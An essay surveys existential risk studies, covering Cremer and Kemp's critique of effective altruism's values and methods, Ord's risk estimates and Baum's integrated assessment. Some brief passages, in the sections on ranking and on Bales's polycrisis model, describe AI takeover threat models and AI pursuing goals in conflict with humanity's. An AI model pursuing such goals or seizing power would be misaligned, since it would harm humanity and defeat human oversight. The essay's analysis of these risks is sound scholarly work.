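# Existential risk scholars' critique of effective altruism's focus on AI

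## The 2021 paper and its argument about values

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It has its own funders, organisations and online forum. It began with charity evaluation and global poverty, but many effective altruists now give priority to existential risk, usually defined as the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. They tend to rank artificial intelligence first among these risks. Some scholars who study the same dangers object to that ranking, though they do not say that AI is safe. They argue that effective altruists and their funders judge the dangers to humanity by a narrow set of values and with weak methods, and that AI ranks first partly for that reason.

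These scholars work in existential risk studies, the academic study of human extinction and global catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers did most to start the field, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than Bostrom's existential risk because it covers any risk of very large worldwide loss, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, whether or not the loss is permanent.

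In *Democratising Risk*, the central text of the critique, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's founding outlook was too unrepresentative and too weak in its methods for anyone to rely on. Both worked in the field themselves. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at FHI, whose director's ideas she was criticising, and Luke Kemp was at CSER. In an interview with Jones and Klemperer (2022), in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, Kemp recalled joining the movement in Australia in 2017, drifting away, and coming back at the end of 2018 because it was almost impossible to work on catastrophic risk without dealing with effective altruists. Answering readers' questions under her forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that of course people should work on existential risk, and that she and Kemp were both longtermists, though probably not of the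 techno-utopian kind.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the outlook they attack the "techno-utopian approach". They find it in Bostrom's early papers and in most of the field's well-known books, including *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It rests on three beliefs. Transhumanists value going beyond the human condition, as modified humans, cyborgs or minds running on computers, because such beings could live far longer and better than people do now. Total utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, so a happy life counts the same no matter who lives it or when. Strong longtermists hold that in many important choices the best option is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future.

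The beliefs reinforce one another. Total utilitarians think a future with more people in it matters more, and transhumanism makes the possible number enormous. Cremer and Kemp collect estimates that start at 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. The estimates rise to 10³⁸ simulated minds per century if our descendants settle the local supercluster of galaxies and turn its matter into computers, and to 10⁵⁸ simulations with wider expansion. Even with the lowest figure, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected gain of 10¹⁰ lives, more than everyone now alive. A strong longtermist can therefore conclude that a very small reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving millions of people today.

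Bostrom wrote these commitments into the vocabulary of the field. In 2002 he defined an existential risk by an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he changed the second half to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", and he listed four ways in which things could go wrong:

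- humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity;
- humanity never gets there, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or stops progressing;
- humanity gets there, but in an irredeemably flawed way;
- humanity gets there and then comes to ruin before fulfilling its potential.

Bostrom defines technological maturity as the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". Ord's 2020 definition of existential risk is shorter than Bostrom's and does not mention technological maturity. He defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

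Cremer and Kemp illustrate the implications of Bostrom's list with a scenario in which people live sustainably and as equals for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Under his typology, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same class as a nuclear war that soon kills everybody. They expect most people would find this strange. A total utilitarian might not. Ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. That is a tiny fraction of the 10³⁸ minds in a single century of cosmic settlement, so almost all of the possible value is lost in both cases.

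Cremer and Kemp go too far when they suggest that the approach makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. Two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad, and a total utilitarian would consider 10¹⁷ good lives far better than none. Ord would also doubt that the quiet world could last. He puts the natural risk of extinction at up to 0.05% per century, and at the top of that range a society with no new defences would survive for about 200,000 years on average. He therefore warns that giving up further technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no analysis showing that humanity could not protect itself with present technology and redirected resources, and that people could build defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without building everything else. The point about the definition holds whoever is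 right, because even a quiet world guaranteed to last a billion years would count as a catastrophe.

### What counts as an existential risk

The two critics prefer Bostrom's wording to Ord's in one respect, even though Ord's does not mention technological maturity. Readers can see Bostrom's values and reject them, whereas an abstract word like "potential" can hide values, sometimes even from the researcher using it.

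Ord deliberately leaves the word "potential" open. He takes humanity's potential to be the entire set of possible futures. He proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a minimum, a state he calls existential security, and then hold a Long Reflection, a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody could follow this order. Humanity cannot know whether it has reached existential security without knowing what counts as an existential catastrophe. That depends on what its potential is, which the Long Reflection was supposed to settle.

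Ord can reply that people can keep their options open before they rank them, much as someone can save money before deciding how to spend it. The reply works for an asteroid strike, as the two critics more or less grant, because almost nobody wants the impact. It fails where protecting one future means closing off another. Transhumanists and people who fear technology disagree about whether slowing it down is a loss or a safeguard, and trying to keep every option open doesn't help in choosing between their views. Ord also counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, and calling a society a dystopia is itself a moral judgement.

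Cremer and Kemp find another such judgement in Ord's treatment of collapse. In *The Precipice*, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but they say he does not explain why farming, cities or states bring humanity closer to its potential. They add that it is unclear why a long future without industry would be abhorrent to people who value virtue, freedom or equality. Some readers on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, disagreed. One called a future with a child and infant mortality of 48.6% abhorrent, and another pointed out that most pre-industrial societies were neither free nor equal. These are good moral reasons to fear a collapse, but Cremer and Kemp's complaint was that the definition allows people to leave such reasons unstated.

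The definition of existential risk also lacks thresholds for how much potential must be lost, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable the event must be. Two careful researchers can therefore study the same event and disagree about whether it is an existential risk without either being mistaken. Journalists also repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century as a chance of extinction, which is a much narrower category.

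As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the subject into four:

- extinction ethics: how good or bad human extinction would be under different moral views;
- existential ethics: how good or bad different forms of society are, and therefore what would count as a loss of potential;
- catastrophic risk: what contributes to global catastrophes, and how probable they are;
- extinction risk: what contributes to the chance that humans die out, global catastrophes included.

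For example, researchers could estimate the chance of a nuclear war, and the chance that the war and the nuclear winter after it would leave no survivors, without agreeing on any moral question. Whether a surviving world of scattered villages would have lost its potential is a question for existential ethics, and researchers would not need to answer it before making their estimates.

The proposal appealed to readers who disliked much else in the paper. One sceptical commenter was persuaded that the field should keep extinction apart from other existential risks, because extinction is an objective state and "potential" is not. Another liked the idea but doubted that it would change many decisions, since people's estimates differ mostly because they expect different futures. The proposal also leaves a funder with a fixed budget to decide how much a small chance of extinction matters beside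 a larger chance of losing a tenth of humanity. Better risk analysis will improve the estimates of both probabilities but will not settle how much weight to give each outcome. The two critics partly acknowledge this, accepting that judging whether a protective measure is proportionate will require a debate about existential ethics.

### Whose values

Cremer and Kemp argue that an unrepresentative minority currently supplies the weights. They think the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism is probably rare in the world's population. That is a reasonable guess, but their evidence for it is thin. They cite a survey by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians.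 But in the same survey 25.9% favoured deontology, the ethics of duties and rights, and 18.2% favoured virtue ethics, so the figure for consequentialism is better evidence that philosophers disagree than that consequentialists are a fringe.

For transhumanism, the critics cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association. Ninety per cent were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. The survey shows who joins an association, but as the critics acknowledge, nobody knows how many other people would accept the ideas if someone explained them. The psychological studies they cite are more relevant but inconclusive. Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that support for adding future people depends on the context. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that lay people's intuitions about extinction agree with the experts' arguments in some settings, but that the answers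 depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be true. They argue that when nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one theory guide decisions that affect everyone. Philosophers close to the techno-utopian approach have tried to deal with this uncertainty by weighting each theory by their confidence in it. But total utilitarianism still tends to win once the future population is large. Someone who gives it a confidence of only 1% and multiplies by 10¹⁶ lives gets 10¹⁴, which far outweighs the total under any theory that counts only the people alive now.

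The critics argue that what a few academics believe matters because these academics seek influence and get it. A vision-setting report of the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risk, the British prime minister Boris Johnson referred to Ord, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, takes the field's advice to government. In the interview with Jones and Klemperer, Kemp went further and called most of EA's leaders "epistocrats", people who think that the most knowledgeable should run the world. The interview contains no survey of these leaders or statement from them to support Kemp's impression.

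According to Cremer's post, some reviewers told her and Kemp that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it did not dominate the field if it did. The paper addresses this objection by treating the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single author has to match in full, just as one can speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ. An ideal type is good enough for describing a tradition but is a weaker basis for criticism, because a researcher who works on extinction and cares nothing for posthuman minds can fairly say that the objections to transhumanism do not apply to their work. Cremer and Kemp accept this in a footnote and limit each objection to the publications that rely on the idea it targets.

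There may be many such researchers. A commenter on the forum imagined someone who wants eight billion ordinary humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of present ones. At 80 years a life, that makes ten trillion future lives, which count as a hundred billion. Together they still matter more than ten times as much as everyone alive today. The commenter argued that, for many practical purposes, this person would make the same choices as a techno-utopian. The example depends on adding up future lives, which some philosophers refuse to do, but they can still oppose extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks it is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and Johann Frick because humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

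Cremer and Kemp cite both philosophers with approval. They hold that many moral views support concern about extinction but few support strong longtermism. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about extinction. They disagree about stagnation and collapse, which people judge according to what they hope humanity will become, and about how much living people should give up for a tiny reduction in risk. The same commenter conceded that without strong longtermism the case for research on extinction looks many orders of magnitude weaker, unless the danger is likely enough to worry people for their own sake. Much therefore depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe from AI is, which is more a question of evidence than of values.

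The paper's suspicion of minority values drew the sharpest reply. One commenter wrote that majorities held abhorrent views about animals, women and people of other races for most of history, and asked whether Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet. Another answered that the great majority of minority views are wrong, and that we remember the few that turned out right. Neither remark quite addresses the paper's argument, which does not ask anyone to keep quiet. Reformers like Mill argued in public and had to win over a parliament before anything changed. Cremer and Kemp want a similar process for policies against existential risk. Scholars could propose what they like, but deliberative assemblies would consider their recommendations, and a wider body of citizens would then have to approve them.

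### The case for deliberation

"Democratising Risk" uses the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of democracy as rule by a large, cognitively diverse group whose members have equal power, deliberate together and then combine their preferences, for instance by majority vote. It argues for democracy partly on grounds of fairness, since everyone will bear the risks. It also claims that democratic groups get better answers, relying on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

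Hong and Page modelled agents searching for the best solution to a hard problem. Each agent searches in its own way until it can find nothing better, and then another agent continues from there. They proved that, under certain conditions, a group drawn at random from a large pool will beat a group of the best individual performers. The top performers search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. In a mixed group, someone can usually find an improvement. Landemore builds on this to argue that an inclusive democracy will, on average, choose better than even a small group of wise people.

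The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. One of them is that for every solution short of the best, some agent in the pool can improve on it, and in the proof the group of top performers ends up as copies of a single agent. The philosopher Daniel Singer later defended the computer simulations that Hong and Page ran alongside the proof, arguing that diversity explains why the mixed groups did well in them. A more basic difficulty in applying the theorem to existential risk is that all the agents in the model agree on what makes one solution better than another, while Cremer and Kemp turn to democracy largely because people disagree about which futures are better. At most, the theorem supports a more diverse group of forecasters and risk analysts, and it gives no reason to think that an assembly will find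 the right values.

A commenter who had written a doctoral thesis on democracy objected that, even on matters of fact, results of this kind usually assume that voters are not systematically biased. When voters are, the commenter argued, a less democratic body can do better, such as an independent central bank. Another commenter complained that the paper does not mention how hard it is to give future generations a say. That is a serious gap in a proposal about the long-term future, because the people with the most at stake cannot take part.

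Cremer and Kemp's last argument is that democracy works as a fail-safe. They say voters will not tolerate a catastrophe that might kill them, and ordinary citizens would never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. They add that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. The claim about war is too strong. As a commenter pointed out, the research they cite concerns wars between democracies, and most studies find little or no link between democracy and a country's general readiness to fight. Another reader noted that during the pandemic governments confined whole populations to their homes, often under emergency powers, and that the public often strongly approved. Frightened voters may therefore do little to restrain extreme measures.

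The commenter with the thesis on democracy predicted that an informed global assembly would cut spending on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. Another replied that if the arguments for longtermism are any good, they should be able to convince a random group of people, and that it would be worth knowing if they couldn't. This is probably the best argument for holding an assembly, because it doesn't rely on a theorem and it uses the assembly to test the arguments without giving it the final decision.

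In 2024, *Democratising Risk* became a chapter in a book from Open Book Publishers (Cremer and Kemp 2024). Cremer and Kemp kept the argument but reworded their definition of existential ethics to clearly cover how societies should be structured in the present. They also added references to other chapters and a box of highlights at the front. In the box, which is blunter than the main text, they write that the techno-utopian approach defines existential risk "not in terms of human extinction" but by the loss of value, although extinction comes first in Bostrom's 2013 definition. The grant and citation figures still date from 2021, and Cremer and Kemp do not reply in the chapter to the objections from the forum.

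## How the critics say AI came to be ranked first, and their multi-hazard alternative

People who share all the values of the techno-utopian approach must still decide which danger is most likely to ruin the future they hope for. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord recalled the estimates from his book. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He gave pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. Cremer and Kemp think that rankings like this one depend a good deal on how the field looks for risks.

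### The search for a single killer

According to the two critics, analysts take hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone, which requires describing how it would do so. For climate change, decades of data constrain the description, and a sceptic can check whether heat or crop failure would reach everyone, but nobody can check a story about a machine that hasn't been built. Such stories therefore stay under consideration because no one can rule them out, and a field that works this way, the critics write, "will end up writing science fiction".

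The well-measured hazards then rank lower because Ord separates direct risks from risk factors, which raise existential risk without directly causing existential catastrophe. He would put some resources into risk factors but gives priority to direct risks. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody understands society or the climate well enough to draw this line, when economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead. As far as they can tell, a risk counts as "direct" if somebody can tell a story about it with only three or four steps. AI meets that test, even though Ord calls the case for it "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

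Ord's 2024 talk illustrates what bothers the critics. He said he had not rated nuclear war higher partly because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. The pathway from AI to extinction isn't scientifically established either, yet he rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Research on nuclear winter gives grounds for expecting survivors, whereas a hostile and very capable AI system might hunt survivors down. The impossibility of ruling out an AI catastrophe does not fully explain the asymmetry. In 2002 Bostrom worried about nanobots that could destroy the biosphere, which nobody can rule out either, yet they are nowhere near the top of Ord's list. But ignorance about AI justifies only a wide range of probabilities, so Ord needs a further reason for settling on 10%. He relies partly on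 a survey of machine learning researchers, which Cremer and Kemp consider poor evidence. Ord himself cautions, in a passage quoted in the forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

### Multiplying by the future

Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation by Bostrom to show how astronomically large values affect the result. In it, a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist supposedly makes cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

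The figures don't fit together. One per cent of 10⁵⁴ is 10⁵², the cut in risk is 10⁻²⁰, and the product is 10³² lives. A hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰. Part of the discrepancy comes from the quotation, because the 10⁵⁴ in Bostrom's 2013 paper is a number of years of simulated life, which makes about 10⁵² lives of a century each. The rest is Bostrom's. A forum reader who started from 10⁵² lives, in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, got

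10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

which is still ten billion times Bostrom's answer. A smaller sum in the same paper does work: 10¹⁶ lives, multiplied by a cut of one millionth of one percentage point, gives 10⁸ lives, or a hundred times a million.

Bostrom's error understates his own case, since the correct figure is larger. Still, anyone who uses such sums should worry that a factor of ten billion can go missing without affecting the conclusion. The sums also can't rank one existential hazard above another. If AI and climate change threaten the same future, the size of that future cancels out, leaving only the probabilities and how far money can reduce them. But the sums do make everything on the existential list vastly more important than everything off it, which is why it matters so much to Cremer and Kemp that climate change is treated as a mere risk factor.

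The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are inflated. One reason to agree is that a future of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth would take about a billion years. If humanity faced Ord's one-in-six chance of catastrophe in every century, it would last about 600 years on average, and surviving this century would add roughly six more centuries instead of ten million. Longtermists answer that the risk will fall once humanity has made itself safe. That may be true, but the estimate then depends on a forecast about the distant future.

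Cremer and Kemp also raise Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look rational. They suggest that the field ignore risks below some threshold of plausibility. John Halstead, whose work on climate change they criticise, replied under Cremer's forum post that such a rule would also imply that people shouldn't vote, because in most American states the chance that one vote decides an election is below one in ten million. He added that Bostrom and others close to him had raised the problem first and were doing most of the work on it.

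The dispute matters for anyone who defends work on AI even if the probability of catastrophe is minute. It hardly affects Ord's argument, because his estimate of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within a century is alarming even without multiplying it by the size of the stakes.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities, exposure and responses

Cremer and Kemp would replace the search for a single deadly hazard with the kind of analysis that climate scientists and disaster researchers use. This approach divides risk into four determinants: the hazard, the vulnerabilities that let it do harm, the exposure of people and systems to it, and the response. Analysts then trace how a failure in one place causes others elsewhere.

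Volcanoes illustrate the difference between the two approaches. Ord considers supervolcanoes, whose eruptions might be large enough to threaten humanity directly. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection of work linked to CSER, summarise a study of much smaller eruptions by Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole. The study mapped active volcanoes against factories, transport routes and other globally important infrastructure. A modest eruption in the wrong place could do worldwide damage because so much infrastructure lies near it (exposure) and because firms elsewhere may have no other supplier (vulnerability). Governments could add to the harm by stopping exports to protect their own citizens. Someone who looks only at the size of the eruption misses most of this, along with the cheapest remedies, such as a second shipping route.

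Two frameworks from 2018 take a similar approach. Shahar Avin and colleagues classify global catastrophes by the critical system under threat, the mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Under this scheme, a volcanic winter and a nuclear winter are much alike, since both threaten the food supply by blocking sunlight, and the same emergency food plan might help with either. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, concentrates on vulnerabilities and exposures, partly because these offer extra opportunities to reduce risk. Cremer and Kemp like both frameworks but point out that neither covers the dangers of the response, and that few people use them. By May 2021, *Governing Boring Apocalypses* had 24 citations, compared with 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk.

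Kemp took the approach furthest with climate change. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of warming, including societal collapse and human extinction. They wanted studies of how food shortages, water shortages, economic damage and conflict could reinforce one another until whole societies failed together, even if none of these could cause human extinction alone. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such scenarios deserved study but denied that they were neglected, because climate science and public debate already rely heavily on an extreme emissions pathway known as RCP8.5. In their response, *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) maintained that these risks are both plausible and neglected, and that studying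 them is safe.

Ord's 2024 talk gives Burgess and his co-authors some support. Ord said the world was clearly not on RCP8.5 and was heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard paths. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from a chance of about one in six that the true figure was above 4.5°C. Such extreme warming now looks less likely, so Ord thinks the risk from climate change is lower than he previously thought. But these updates are about temperature, while Kemp's argument is mainly about what societies do at a given temperature, and Ord says little about that in his talk.

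### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that climate change has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction directly, which is Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Suppose it also raises the chance of nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%, and that 2% of nuclear wars end in extinction. Then its total contribution is

0.1% + (15% − 10%) × 2% = 0.2%.

Counting one interaction doubled the risk from climate change, so Cremer and Kemp are right that leaving interactions out can badly distort an estimate. But the resulting 0.2% is still only a fiftieth of Ord's 10% for AI. The example is already generous, because it assumes a 0.2% chance that nuclear war causes extinction even without climate change, which is twice Ord's figure. If climate change made nuclear war certain, the total would still be only 1.9%. AI also interacts with other risks. Ord mentions that language models could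 help more people make dangerous pathogens, which would count towards both AI and pandemics.

Interactions alone therefore don't move AI out of first place. Ranking climate change first would require many more channels of harm, deadlier ones, or a much lower estimate of the risk from AI. Most of the disagreement is about the AI estimate. If it were 0.1%, climate change would rank first in the example, but funders have no agreed method for determining whether 0.1% or 10% is closer to the truth.

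Ord's revisions don't settle the question either. In the talk he gave no new estimates and said none of the old ones had changed much. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45% of the field's funding. On AI, he was reassured that language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by acting in the world), but he noted that the largest technology companies had begun to race one another. He expected that people would be able to build agents out of language models. They have since done so, which makes his point about agents less reassuring.

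### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Cremer and Kemp's second charge, separate from the ranking, is that the field assumes nobody can stop a technology and so asks only how to build it safely. In *The Precipice*, Ord accepts that slowing or halting AI could help avoid the danger, but he recommends research on aligned AI. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development ceases. Other scholars think military and economic competition forces states to build anything that offers a large advantage. The usual advice is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why this would be easier than a ban, since it requires governments to predict which inventions will be dangerous and adjust the pace of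 each.

One reply to the critics is that a single laboratory can do safety research without anyone's permission, while a moratorium needs the agreement of everyone near the frontier of AI development. The critics' historical example does not fully answer this. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and research seems to have dwindled. But armies lost little by giving up rainmaking, whereas advanced AI could bring both profit and military power. A commenter on the forum could not see how the United States, China and Russia would all forgo it without the kind of global governance that the critics also distrust. A commenter elsewhere in the thread pointed out that stopping a particular technology need not mean opposing economic growth, and that many jurisdictions already forbid governments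 to use facial recognition.

Cremer and Kemp suspect that the future scholars in the field hope for influences which technologies they propose to ban. They note that these scholars often propose bans on risky biological research, and that AI is central to the techno-utopian future while the engineering of deadlier viruses is not. A more ordinary explanation is that virus research has no comparable industry behind it. Ord complained in 2024 that even this research was continuing more or less as before.

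Since 2021, halting AI has become a mainstream proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation within the field, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No general pause followed. In 2024 Ord suggested that governments might outlaw advanced AI agents and keep the benefits of other systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). It has not become law.

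Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The critics were right that the field had given too little thought to stopping. The forecast supports the sceptics' point that one company can do very little by stopping alone, though it doesn't show what a binding agreement would achieve.

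The two charges are in tension. Cremer and Kemp treat the risk from AI as speculative when they discuss priorities, but call developing advanced AI particularly dangerous when they discuss policy. Both statements can be true, since someone who hears that a bridge may be unsafe can refuse to cross it without knowing the odds. It is also fair to tell Ord that someone who believes in a 10% risk should look harder at stopping. But the world would give up far more under a moratorium than it does for safety research, so it is hard to see how evidence good enough to justify a moratorium could be too weak to justify putting AI near the top of the list.

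### When the cure is dangerous

Response risk is the danger created by the measures people take against another danger. Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper on the possibility that a future invention will, by default, devastate civilisation. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watching the feeds can send in the police before a crime. The critics fear that an autocrat would welcome the idea. They cite the nuclear age, when fear of sudden war led the United States to give its presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and to become more secretive, without clearly making anyone safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

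Several commenters thought this unfair to Bostrom, who doesn't say that the hypothesis is true and who discusses at length how a despot could abuse such surveillance. Cremer answered that what matters is how readers interpret his work. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and had told magazine readers that fundamental changes to policing or global governance might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. Both points are sound, because "argues for" misdescribes a conditional proposal, and a box of policy implications makes it easy to forget the condition.

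AI may offer a better example of response risk than surveillance does. People who feared dangerous AI helped to found OpenAI and later Anthropic, and Ord names both companies in his account of the race that now worries him. A moratorium would also carry response risks, because someone would have to inspect data centres and punish violators. This enforcement would still be far less intrusive than a camera on every citizen, since training the largest models takes rare chips and very large buildings.

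### AI as many hazards, and the people who make them

People can use the four-determinant approach without worrying less about AI. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, applies similar thinking to AI itself in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He sets aside the usual scenario of one overwhelmingly powerful system and assumes that power stays spread among many governments and companies, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. He claims that AI will cause many separate harms, that these will make one another much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

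The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. They interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality causes unrest, repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, rich people protect themselves and lose interest in fixing the problems, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Bales sees three routes from there to catastrophe. First, a few people or states could gain lasting control. Second, competition could push everyone to hand decisions to AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for human welfare, such as GDP. The third is the familiar AI takeover, which would require less capable systems if society had already given them power and lost the means to resist.

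Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI could strengthen defences. His model has no probabilities, so it can't confirm Ord's 10% estimate. But readers who doubt that estimate because they find the story of a single rogue machine far-fetched may find some of these routes easier to believe.

Kemp's later work also keeps AI among the main dangers. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, he uses "Goliath" for a society in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He argues that a few powerful groups, including the arms industry, fossil fuel companies and large technology firms, produce most of today's catastrophic risk. He and Cremer had already written in 2021 that the makers of the worst hazards often control the means of surveillance as well. This is still largely an account of hazards,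 but it calls for a different response. A funder who accepts Ord's ranking might pay for research on making AI systems safe, whereas Kemp would start by taking power away from the companies that build them.

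## Seth Baum's approach: AI risk analysed alongside other catastrophes

Seth Baum wanted researchers to analyse AI together with other dangers well before Cremer and Kemp wrote their paper, but his moral premises are closer to Ord's than to theirs. In a letter on his website, Baum (2026) dates his research on AI takeover to 2011, the year he and Tony Barrett, another risk analyst, founded GCRI. In *I am Seth Baum, AMA!*, a question-and-answer session with effective altruists, Baum (2015) explained that they had seen no institute applying rigorous risk analysis to all the risks. He added that most institutional funders had programmes on only one risk at a time.

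This was a complaint about method. In the same session Baum wrote that value counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs, and that most people are mistaken not to focus mainly on global catastrophic risk. Baum and Barrett begin their plan for an "integrated assessment" of all the risks with the principle of maximising expected value. Cremer and Kemp distrust the use of that principle in this field.

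When a reader asked which risks worried him most, Baum said he avoided ranking them because they interact (armies might use AI in nuclear command and control, for example) and because the order depends on the time period. He thought people should instead rank the actions open to them, since they sometimes have better opportunities to reduce a smaller risk. That is sensible advice for an astronomer who could work on asteroids. But a funder still has to estimate the risk from AI, because the size of the risk limits how much any action can reduce it.

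Baum shares some of the critics' doubts about Ord. In *Book Review*, Baum (2022) called Ord's *The Precipice* an excellent contribution but faulted its emphasis on only the most extreme scenarios, its use of quantitative risk analysis and Ord's strong belief in civilisation's resilience.

### A double catastrophe

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, worked through a case that nobody can judge by studying one risk at a time. It concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering in which people would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. The programme might cost as little as several billion dollars a year, and would take roughly ten years to deploy. The scenario has four steps:

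1. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and an alarmed world starts injecting particles. Temperatures stabilise, but emissions continue, so the amount of masked warming grows.
2. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within about five years, so somebody must keep replacing them. Stopping would be so harmful that nobody is likely to stop by choice.
3. A nuclear war or a pandemic destroys society's ability to continue. If a broad coalition of countries ran the programme, the collapse would have to be enormous. Neither world war would have been large enough, because countries such as the United States kept their industry.
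4. Temperatures jump by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper came out. The survivors have already lost trade, fuel and fertiliser. Now farmers don't know what to plant, since every few years a different crop may suit their region.

Baum and his co-authors present this as plausible but not likely, and say they cannot rule out human extinction. Researchers now call the jump in the fourth step termination shock. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* reports that they still disagree about how serious and how manageable it would be (SRM is solar radiation management, the wider family of such schemes).

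Baum and colleagues then ask whether the world should use the technology at all. They count only outcomes that permanently destroy advanced civilisation, because they think these dominate any calculation of expected value. Let *p* be the chance of such an outcome without geoengineering, *q* the chance with it, and *V* the value of a civilisation that survives. The expected gain from geoengineering is then approximately

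(1 − *q*)*V* − (1 − *p*)*V* = (*p* − *q*)*V*.

The size of *V* again makes no difference, so the decision depends on which probability is smaller. This is roughly Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome.

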